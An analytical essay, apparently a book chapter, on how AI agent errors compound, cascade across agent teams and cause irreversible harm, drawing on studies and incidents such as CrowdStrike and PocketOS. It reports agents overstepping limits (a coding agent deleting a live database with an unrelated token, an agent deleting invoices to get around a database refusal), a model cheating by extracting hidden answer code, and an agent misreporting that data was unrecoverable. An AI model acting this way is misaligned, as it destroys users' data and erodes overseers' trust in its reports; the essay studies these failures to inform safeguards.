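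*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this problem is general. For any curve like those Hamilton and METR fitted, some mix of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve even if the risk rose during every task. More tasks or more precise timing would not help. Repeated runs of the same task do help, and Zhao used them to analyze METR's data, finding no evidence that the risk falls. For some leading models, the results suggest that it rises, but only if the first hour of a long task is as easy as a one-hour task. Researchers have to examine what happens during a run to learn whether errors grow within it.

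### When one mistake leads to another

Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. This let them separate new mistakes from old ones carried forward.

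All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, which contradicts the assumption that every step is equally likely to go wrong.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the text in front of the model or from the model's own mistakes in that text. To separate the two, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect, so length alone did them little harm. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model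 trained to continue a text in the most likely way will continue a text full of errors with more errors.

This is compounding in the strong sense, but Qwen3 models that reason before answering avoided it. They were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Leaving older turns out of the model's input also helped. Telling models to check their earlier totals worked less well, because the checks used up the space available for text and sometimes introduced new arithmetic mistakes.

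Most current agents use reasoning models, so self-conditioning in this form is probably a smaller problem for them, though it may still occur in messier tasks. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed agent runs and judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% in a simulated web shop and 48% in a simulated household. In the shop, for example, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The team warns that these judgements are subjective, and an agent can also repeat itself because it hasn't found a better approach.

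Even with reasoning switched on, a model can make more errors on the same steps when they are part of a longer task. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, chains of small calculations in which each result feeds into the next. The model did each of 100 chains eight times as a 24-step task and eight times as the first half of a 48-step task. It got the same 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when Zhao doubled its task from 48 steps to 96.

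Most of the drop on the first model came from the longer lists of numbers in its instructions, which added only 144 tokens, or word fragments. The model made more mistakes even on the same opening steps, which earlier mistakes can't explain, so the longer task was harder from the start. Both models are small and the task is pure arithmetic, so we can't infer much from the size of the effect about a leading agent doing office work. But the result means a company can't safely estimate an agent's reliability on a long job by testing the pieces separately and multiplying the results.

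### When agents repair their own mistakes

The simple model also leaves out repair. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and fixes 90% of these mistakes before they matter. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the chance that 100 steps end without one rises from 37% to 90%, the same gain as if the agent made a tenth as many mistakes and fixed none.

Long tasks are hard to explain unless agents repair some of their mistakes. If a week-long programming job takes an agent 2,000 tool calls (an invented figure), a 50% success rate with no repair would require fewer than one mistake in 2,800 calls. An agent that writes code, runs it and reads the error messages almost certainly makes more mistakes than that and fixes most of them. The 90% is also invented, but the direction of change is clear enough. In a comparison of failed runs, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete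 Long Software Tasks* found that GPT-4 tended to repeat an action that had failed, while a newer model was much better at adapting after a mistake. Ord noticed that METR's human testers succeeded on more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, where a half-life fitted to their shorter tasks would predict about 6%. He suggested that people might be better than agents at correcting failed steps, though a mixture of stronger and weaker testers could produce the same pattern.

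An agent can fix a mistake only if something reveals it, as a program crash does immediately. The METR study found that agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to look for relevant information. Nothing alerted the agent that used a single fruit fly to represent the whole group. The mistakes that remain after an agent has fixed the obvious ones are therefore likely to be hard for a human reviewer to spot too. METR's latest results fit this pattern, according to Newsroom America. Models keep improving where software can check the answer but do worse on work that needs judgement. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in that test useful.

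Repair also has to come in time. The agent that deleted 48,218 files noticed its mistake only afterwards.

Outside checks can stop errors from building up even when the agent misses them. When Zhao restarted the chain at step 25 from a verified result, the error rate over the second half fell back to the level of a short task. In the simple model, suppose software checks the work of a 99% reliable agent after every ten steps and sends it back to redo any block that contains a mistake. If the check is perfect, every run finishes without errors and takes about 11 extra steps per 100. If it catches nine in ten faulty blocks, 90% of runs finish without errors. This works for calculations and code, where the agent can redo a faulty block, but not for emails that have already been sent.

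### Failed tasks and harmful errors

All of these figures count failed tasks, whereas the argument about oversight concerns harm. The two overlap only partly, as the online shop shows:

| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | The agent archives the right customers | The agent removes every customer past the cut-off, and their invoices with them |
| Task failed | The database rejects the command, and the agent stops and reports this | The agent deletes the invoices, then crashes before it reaches the customers |

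An automatic test that checked only whether any customers past the three-year cut-off remained would pass the run that destroyed the invoices and fail the one in which the agent sensibly stopped.

METR faced a version of this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts such runs as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11 hours. Counting the same runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers neither figure robust. A company that checks only whether the work got done would unknowingly be using something close to the second method.

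A success rate therefore puts neither an upper nor a lower limit on harm. Suppose one agent completes 95% of 1,000 jobs and fails harmlessly on the rest, but deletes something it shouldn't in 2% of the jobs it completes. That makes 19 harmful runs. Another agent completes only 80% and stops with a clear report whenever it gets stuck, so it does no harm. The first agent would have the longer time horizon. METR's tasks could not reveal this difference in harm, because they are self-contained, with little around them for an agent to damage.

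Better self-correction can increase harm. The shop's agent deleted the invoices to get around the database's refusal, where a weaker agent might have given up. Agents use the same skill to work around bugs and safeguards, and judging them by their success rate rewards it in both cases.

The chance of harm also grows with the length of a run, though the error rate is different. If one tool call in 10,000 does damage, a run of 2,000 calls has an 18% chance of including at least one damaging call, and a company with 100 such runs a day should expect about 20 damaging calls daily. The true rate could be one in 10,000 or one in ten million, depending on the agent's permissions and surroundings as well as the model. A company can estimate it only by counting damaging actions, including those in runs that completed the task.

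## How errors spread across many agents

An error can also spread from the run where it began to other agents and systems. This is the second half of the argument's second premise, and it matters to any company that connects its agents or runs many copies of one.

Many agents can fail at once for two different reasons. In a cascade, an error passes from one agent or system to others that rely on its output. In a common-cause failure, many agents fail together because they share a model, an instruction, a tool or a source of data.

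Suppose the online shop now uses three agents in a row. One reads suppliers' price lists, one sets the shop's prices and one writes the advertising. In a cascade, an error passes from one agent to the next. If the first misreads a wholesale price of $80 as $8, the second may set a retail price of $12, and the third may email the offer to 20,000 customers. The shop also runs 50 copies of an agent that answers customers' emails. These can have a common-cause failure, in which one fault affects all of them even though they never exchange a message. If their instructions give the wrong deadline for returning goods, all 50 give wrong advice from the first email on.

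A check between the agents can stop the cascade, for example a rule that puts any price change above 30% on hold. A compartment, meaning a barrier that limits how far an error can reach, can also stop it, for example by letting an agent change the prices of only one type of product. Neither would help the 50 email agents much, because nothing passes between them that a program could check, and every compartment would contain the same wrong deadline. They need diversity, so that no single flaw is present in all of them, or staged release, in which a few agents get new instructions before the rest. Diversity would do little to stop the cascade, because a pricing agent built on another company's model would still receive the wrong $8.

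### A branching model

Epidemiologists use a simple model of infection that also works for cascades. Suppose each flawed output reaches k other agents, and each of them passes the error on in its own output with probability q. One flawed output then leads, on average, to this many more:

*R = k × q*

If a flawed output reaches four agents and half of them pass the error on, it leads to two more flawed outputs, so R is 2. At that rate, one error leads to 2 flawed outputs in the first round, then 4, 8, 16 and 32. After five rounds there are 63 flawed outputs, counting the original.

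To contain a cascade, a check has to bring R below 1, but it doesn't have to stop every flawed output. A check that stops 60% of them cuts R to 0.8. Each round is then smaller than the one before, and the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5, however long the process continues. A check that stops only 30% leaves R at 1.4, which gives about 16 flawed outputs after five rounds and 99 after ten.

The model assumes that k and q are the same for every agent and in every round, that agents decide independently, and that there are always new agents to reach, although small teams soon run out of them. The totals are also averages, and some cascades end early. With four recipients and a q of 50%, there is a one in 16 chance that none of them passes the error on. Even when R is below 1, an error can reach an agent whose output matters most, such as one that makes payments. In a chain where each agent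 reports only to the next, R cannot exceed 1, but if each passes the error on 90% of the time, it still gets from the first agent to the sixth 59% of the time.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, use a more detailed version, which takes account of who reads whose output and lets agents drop an error they have adopted. In their model, a small error grows at first if

*β × ρ(A) > δ*

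Here β is the chance that one agent adopts the error from another in a given round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. The term ρ(A) is calculated from the map of connections between agents and is larger when an error has more routes to circulate. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to four team layouts, δ was between 0 and 0.025 in the best fits, so agents that had adopted the error almost never dropped it.

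### Routes from one agent to another

The most obvious way for an error to spread between agents is through a message. Xie and colleagues measured how far one error spread this way in teams of agents built with six widely used frameworks, which are software kits for connecting agents. They put a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved into the standing instructions of the agent that started the work. They counted another agent as having adopted the notice if its output repeated or relied on it, but not if the output rejected it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end, including, in some teams, agents whose role was to review the work or test its quality.

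This is close to a worst case, because developers train models to follow standing instructions and the other agents may have had no way to learn that the notice was out of date. When Xie and colleagues instead put a bare false claim into an ordinary message, it reached the final result in fewer than 12% of runs in most of the settings they tried. So q depends heavily on how much authority a claim seems to have.

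Agents can also lose a correct answer by exchanging messages. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases from an experiment in which teams of agents estimated probabilities. In one, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking that the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. In the other, the agents criticised each other's views until the agent that had been right gave in to the majority.

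When one agent coordinates the others by handing out work and collecting the results, how far an error spreads depends heavily on where it starts. Xie and colleagues planted the notice in two frameworks of this kind. It spread to every agent in both when it started with the coordinator, but to only about 10% of agents in one and 16% in the other when it started with a worker. The coordinator blocked most of the workers' errors but passed on all of its own, so a company with limited time for checking should check the coordinator's output first.

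Shared memory, such as a file of notes that all agents read and add to, lets an error outlast the run that produced it. If the shop's clean-up agent notes that customers count as inactive after three years, an agent that plans next month's mailing may rely on the note long after the clean-up has finished. Here k is the number of agents that will ever read the file, which may be unknown. Later work also builds on the note. In a team of software-writing agents, Xie and colleagues corrected a planted error at the second, fourth or sixth step, by which time the agents had produced 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of flawed work. This shows that late correction leaves more to repair. Xie and colleagues interpret it as growing resistance to correction, but the measure only counts flawed work produced before the correction, which is bound to increase with delay, so it doesn't show that agents become harder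 to correct.

Errors are least visible when they spread through shared tools. Suppose an agent tries to repair the shop's currency converter but misplaces a decimal point. Every agent that uses the converter now gets wrong prices, although no agent has told another anything false. Agents will probably question a calculator's output less than another agent's claim, and a monitor that reads only messages would miss the error. This example combines the two kinds of failure, because one agent's mistake becomes a common cause of errors in all the others.

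A cascade can also spread beyond the company. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents from several organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach.

### Do teams make more mistakes than single agents?

Planting an error shows how far a mistake can spread, but not whether teams do worse than single agents overall. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, office work, programming and a planning game. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which gave 260 combinations, and gave teams and single agents the same tools and total computing budget.

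In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers together without comparing them. A centralised team had a coordinator that checked the workers' results. In a decentralised team, all the agents debated with each other, and a hybrid team combined a coordinator with direct messages between workers. The last column of this table follows from the completion rates:

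| Structure | Error amplification | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The 17.2 factor is an estimate, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. It can't mean 17 times as many failures, because the single agents already failed on 53% of the tasks, so no team could fail even twice as often. Kim, Gu and colleagues put the corresponding ratio of failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3, and their overall completion rates imply an even lower ratio. The factor also can't measure errors passing between agents, since the members of an independent team never see each other's work. It does suggest that errors reach the final result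 more easily when nothing is in place to catch them.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that if n agents each do one part of a job, and one wrong part spoils the whole, the team fails at most n times as often as an agent doing a single part. This helps explain why a team without checks does badly. A team of four agents that each go wrong 5% of the time would fail on 18.5% of jobs. A coordinator that caught three out of four errors would cut this to 4.9%. But one agent doing all four parts at the same error rate would also fail on 18.5% of jobs, so the increase from 5% comes from the amount of work, not the number of agents.

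Teams can also reduce errors. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that teams in which a coordinator or the other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis. Teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more. In financial analysis, where agents could research a company's official filings, news and operations separately, the average score was 0.35 for a single agent and 0.63 for a centralised team. In the planning game, where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by between 39% and 70%. Kim, Gu and colleagues attribute this mainly to agents using their budget on messages about a task one of them could have finished in a few steps, which is a different problem from spreading errors.

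*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is often cited as evidence that teams of agents are fragile. It examines more than 1,600 records of runs from seven frameworks, using models from 2024 and 2025. The frameworks failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. The paper's taxonomy, MAST, developed with the help of six human experts, divides the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification of the result.

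These failure rates don't show how much of the teams' poor performance came from errors that spread. For the same 14 types of failure, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) puts the share from misalignment between agents at 32.3%. But the largest type in that group, at 13.2%, is an agent whose action doesn't match its own reasoning, which can happen to an agent working alone. Missing, incomplete or incorrect verification accounts for 17.3%. MAST is therefore better evidence that teams check their work poorly than that their members mislead each other. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues got a 15.6% improvement by adding a check of whether the result met the overall goal.

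In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared how a local error and a shared one affected the same teams of agents. They organised the agents in six ways, used three sizes of the Qwen language model, and asked questions whose answers required facts from several documents. In some runs they planted false information in one agent's input, and in others they planted it in the input all the agents shared. The local error lowered the teams' accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, and the shared error by 16 to 27. With the shared error, one team's accuracy fell from 38% to 8%. Without planted errors, the largest model was the most accurate in every arrangement, but a shared error still lowered its teams' accuracy by 21 to 33 points.

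This seems to conflict with the result of Xie and colleagues, whose planted notice usually spread to the whole team. But the experiments measured different things, since an agent can repeat a false claim without the team getting the final answer wrong. The agents' access to evidence probably mattered too. In the runs with a local error, the other agents still had the correct documents and could contradict the one that was wrong, whereas in the frameworks the others may have had nothing to check the notice against. If so, cascades are most dangerous where agents depend on each other for facts they cannot look up themselves.

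### A hundred agents with the same flaw

Common-cause failures are easy to underestimate because they don't change the average. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, and each has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, the company will see about one failure a day. If all the failures come from one shared flaw that takes effect on 1% of days, the average is still one a day, but the days look very different:

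| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without any failure | 37% | 99% |
| Days with at least five failures | 0.3% | 1% |
| Days on which all 100 fail | practically never | 1% |

If a person needs half an hour to repair the damage from each failed agent, independent failures take up half an hour of her time on an average day. With the shared flaw, she has nothing to repair for about 100 days and then has 50 hours of work at once. A single correction may remove the flaw from all the agents, but it won't take back the emails they have already sent.

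Real groups of agents fall between these extremes. Even if only a tenth of the risk came from a shared flaw, all 100 agents would fail together about once in 1,000 days, and a company that tracked only its average failure rate would get no warning. The shared cause can also be outside the agents, as when trading programs all react to the same price signal.

Using different models should make it less likely that all the agents fail at once. If the company ran half its agents on one model and half on another, and the two models' flaws were unrelated, 50 agents would fail on about 2% of days, but all 100 would fail on only one day in 10,000. However, models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, which reduces this benefit.

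*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one set of 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models chose among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another set, the rate was 42%, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A company that picks the two best models available may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

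Taking a majority vote does not solve this, because models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right on more than 99% of questions.

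Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A wrong answer can tempt people as well, and if the answer key is wrong, all the good models will seem to make the same mistake. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from doing a long task with tools, where different models may take different paths. The studies show that a company can't assume its agents will fail independently, but they don't measure how often those agents will fail together.

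Correlated errors also weaken the checks meant to stop cascades. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, and found that it overrated models weaker than itself because it marked their answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. In the branching model, a reviewer that catches 60% of errors cuts R from 2 to 0.8. But a reviewer could average 60% by catching every error of some kinds and none of the kinds it makes itself. The errors it misses would then still spread with an R of 2.

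### The CrowdStrike update

The clearest case of a large-scale common-cause failure comes from ordinary software. The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that watches for attacks on a company's computers. Part of Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a routine update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, and Windows computers that installed it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later.

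According to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), the update affected 8.5 million machines, or about 109,000 for every minute it was available. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services. *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), describes how the crashes grounded flights and interrupted hospital care. The machines failed from a common cause, and the disruption then cascaded to people and organisations that relied on them.

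CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a list that was one item too short. The update contained patterns for recognising attacks, and one of them required Falcon to check the 21st value in a list that had only 20. Falcon tried to read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. All the machines had carried this mismatch since February, but a long record of successful updates had not revealed it. CrowdStrike's tests and four earlier updates accepted anything in the 21st position, so Falcon never tried to read it. The program that checked updates before release was also written to expect 21 values.

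Removing the update took 78 minutes, but repairing the machines took days. The removal protected only computers that had not yet installed the update. A crashed computer had to restart and stay online long enough to download the correction. Stanford University's *CrowdStrike Outage Affecting Windows Computers Worldwide* warned that this could take 15 to 20 restarts. If that failed, someone had to start the machine in a special mode, delete the faulty file by hand and restart the machine. If the disk was encrypted, they might first have to find its key. The Record's *IT teams scramble to recover from CrowdStrike incident* quoted a hedge fund employee who said each restart took 10 to 15 minutes.

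Not every machine needed this treatment. The Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises the US Congress, found that most customers could restart their devices and receive the correction automatically. Even so, CrowdStrike did not introduce automated repair methods until 22 July. According to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July, relative to the number before the update. Those percentages include computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers back online was lower.

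A faster reaction would have helped only up to a point because, assuming a steady rate, about a million machines would have crashed in the first ten minutes. The company could have prevented far more harm by sending the update to fewer machines at first.

In a staged release, a company first gives a change to a small group, often called a canary after the birds that warned miners of gas. It then waits and checks whether anything has gone wrong. If the results look normal, it releases the change to a larger group; otherwise, it restores the previous version. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to one in every 1,000 of the machines that eventually crashed, 8,500 would have crashed. Since the machines failed almost at once, a short wait would have been enough to save the rest.

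CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Updates to the attack patterns went to everyone at once because they were meant to respond quickly to new threats. After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing these updates in stages too and gave customers more control over when to install them. As a result, some customers wait longer for protection against a new attack.

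A company can release changes to agents in the same way. A new model, a reworded instruction or an added tool can go to two of 100 agents for a day before the others get it. This works only if the flaw shows up during the wait. A crash shows up immediately, but a one-day trial would not have revealed the drinks manufacturer's surplus of cans, which took weeks to become obvious. Staged release also doesn't help when the agents stay the same but the world changes. If all 100 agents take exchange rates from one website and it publishes a wrong rate, they will all use that rate the same morning.

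### When spread is likely

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general account of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In his terms, a system is interactively complex if its parts affect each other in ways that its operators did not plan and cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another quickly, in a fixed order, with little slack in which to pause or substitute something else. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small faults will eventually combine into a serious accident that nobody understands in time to stop. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

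The two properties do not always occur together. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely stops the others. The shop's three pricing agents form a simple chain, but they are tightly coupled if each new price goes live within seconds. A team of research agents that share notes and tools may interact in ways nobody foresaw, but if its only product is a report that someone reads next week, there is plenty of time to correct errors. Errors are most likely to spread out of control where agents share memory and tools and also act on live systems without a pause.

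The main objection to Perrow comes from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, all complex and tightly coupled, and found remarkably few serious accidents. They credited constant training, spare capacity, several people watching the same operation, and a habit of letting whoever knows most about a problem make the decision. If they are right, a system's design does not by itself determine whether accidents will happen. Critics also complain that Perrow gave no way to measure complexity or tight coupling, which makes it easy to attribute both to a system after it has failed.

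Both objections are fair, and they rule out using the theory to predict how often a group of agents will fail. But the Berkeley findings are less reassuring for agents than for aircraft carriers. The organisations they describe relied for their safety on many experienced people who watched closely and had time to act, and a company usually adopts agents so that it needs fewer such people. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes a related point from Cemri and colleagues, that even capable individuals can fail badly in an organisation with a flawed structure. Better models alone would therefore not be enough to prevent such failures.

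Perrow also warned that safety devices can add complexity. Experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues provide a small example. Coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages or two agents taking on the same job, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in teams with a coordinator and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which added direct messages between workers. More communication gave the agents more chances to catch errors but also created new errors.

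Adding slack, such as a delay before changes take effect, is often safer than adding another agent to check the others. Staged release does this for updates. The shop could do it for its pricing agents by collecting new prices in a file and publishing them each morning, after a simple program has compared them with the previous day's. The agents would be just as likely to misread $80 as $8, but the mistake would stay in the file until morning, leaving time to catch it.

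## Which mistakes can be undone

The argument's third premise is that some of the harm cannot be undone. If people could reverse everything an agent did, their slow reactions would matter much less. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) based *GoEX*, an early design for running agents, on this idea. They argued that people can judge the result of an action more easily than a proposed action, so an agent could act first as long as its user could undo the action afterwards. For actions that can't be undone, they proposed limiting the possible damage in advance, for example by letting an agent read emails but not send them.

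### Who can undo it, at what cost and how soon

In classical AI planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state (*POLAR*, 2026). This definition leaves out who can take those actions, what they cost and how long they take.

Suppose the online shop's agent deletes 11,400 customer records. If the database keeps deleted records for 30 days, the shop's administrator can restore them in ten minutes. If only the hosting company has a copy, the shop has to wait for it, and until it arrives staff cannot tell who has a warranty. If there is no copy, staff could rebuild most of the records from old emails and bank statements, but the work might cost more than the records are worth. For practical purposes, an action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects at acceptable cost in the time available.

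People repair mistakes either by restoring an earlier state, as with a backup, or by compensating for an effect, as with a refund. A refund doesn't erase the original charge, but adds a second payment that offsets it. Both usually leave something behind, and some mistakes are beyond either:

| Mistake | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes customer records | Restore a backup | Orders placed since the backup are missing |
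| The agent charges a customer twice | Refund the second charge | The customer may have paid an overdraft fee |
| The agent sends one customer's home address to another | None | The other customer knows the address |

A company can replace a leaked password so that it no longer works, but it cannot make people forget a leaked medical record they have read. If a shop wrongly tells a customer that her warranty has expired and she throws her coffee machine away, a correction the next day won't bring it back. Physical injuries can also be permanent.

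*Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a related distinction between an agent's context, which software can always roll back by deleting the latest text, and the outside world, which it can roll back only in part. If an agent sends an email and software then deletes that step from its context, the agent carries on as if it had never sent the email, but the recipient still has it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

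PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both companies have an interest in who is blamed, but they agree on how the deletion happened.

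The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a kind of virtual disk, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found the token it needed, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and had not known that it also gave access to everything else in the account. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the live database, without requiring confirmation. By Crane's account, this took nine seconds.

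When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The model produced this explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The agent also quoted an instruction not to run destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Nothing enforced this rule, and it didn't cover deleting a volume, which isn't a Git command.

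PocketOS lost access to its backups too, because Railway kept them on the same volume. Railway's documentation warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Crane's newest usable copy was three months old. He alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then it was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

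On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*). Besides its ordinary backups, Railway keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site in case of events such as a hardware failure. Restoring the data from these took about an hour (SecureWorld, *When the Machine Guesses*). Abdelwahab writes that the agent's command had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. This leaves it unclear whether the command had destroyed them.

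Only Railway could undo the deletion, and it did so about three days later. That was too late for the rental companies, which needed their records on Saturday morning. The result would have been the same if the deletion had taken nine minutes instead of nine seconds, with nobody watching.

The weakness was not specific to agents either. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer reported in a forum post titled *PostgresSQL Volume lost* that they had used the same command to fix a fault and deleted the wrong volume, which held live data.

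### Replit and the Swedish television series

In July 2025 an agent on Replit, another programming platform, deleted the live database of the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The engineer Jack Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. "It turns out Replit was wrong", Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced. The Stack found that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes.

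Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that he said the company had backups. The account of what the agent told Lemkin comes from Lemkin's own posts. If it is right, a more trusting user might have given up on data that was still there. People need to check an agent's claim that something is irreversible, just as they would check its other output. Replit then began separating development databases from live ones automatically and improved its rollback system, according to Fortune (2025).

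The third case probably didn't involve an agent. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to a server, where it deleted an entire edited season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige*. The sources said hundreds of days of work were gone. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). After investigating, TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). This is also one party's account, but a named programme director vouches for it, and no named source supports the AI version.

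The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the series again, but TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027, according to Prada (2026) in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*. The loss was the most lasting of the three because nobody had a working copy of the finished edit. The case is a good argument for testing backups, but it isn't evidence about agents.

### How engineers build an undo

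Most forms of undo start with a snapshot, a copy of the data at one moment. The snapshot has to be stored where the agent's credentials don't reach. They did reach PocketOS's ordinary backups and the Git history of the developer who lost 48,218 files. Keeping several copies with one provider may not be enough. In 2024 Google Cloud mistakenly deleted the systems of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024), Google's copying of data between regions did not stop the deletion, and the fund would have lost everything it stored there without a backup at another company.

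Restoring a snapshot also discards whatever has happened since. With one snapshot a day, a company loses 12 hours of work on average and 24 at most. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the state just before each destructive action, which would make this loss very small if people noticed the mistake quickly. But the method requires software that recognises destructive actions, and it covers only systems the company controls.

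How deleted data can be recovered can also depend on how it was deleted. In May 2026 a Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. A command inside the database had deleted a company's bookings and financial records but left the volume intact. The answer was that Railway has safeguards for deleted volumes but cannot reverse commands inside a database unless the customer has made backups.

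With a grace period, software hides deleted data and erases it only after a set time. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to restore a deleted volume, but the command that the agent used took effect immediately. Railway now applies the same delay to that command. A grace period has to last longer than people take to notice a mistake. PocketOS's volume disappeared on a Friday afternoon, so 48 hours would have ended on Sunday afternoon, which is too early for a company that closes at weekends.

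Staging holds changes in a separate place until someone applies them. On Railway, users can collect several changes, compare them with the current setup and discard any they don't want. Railway also stages restores and keeps the old volume, so a person who restores the wrong backup can go back.

Delayed sending does something similar for messages. If the shop holds every email for 15 minutes, an employee can delete a wrong one during that time. Afterwards she can only send a correction. The delay makes almost no difference for a newsletter, but it might make a login code useless.

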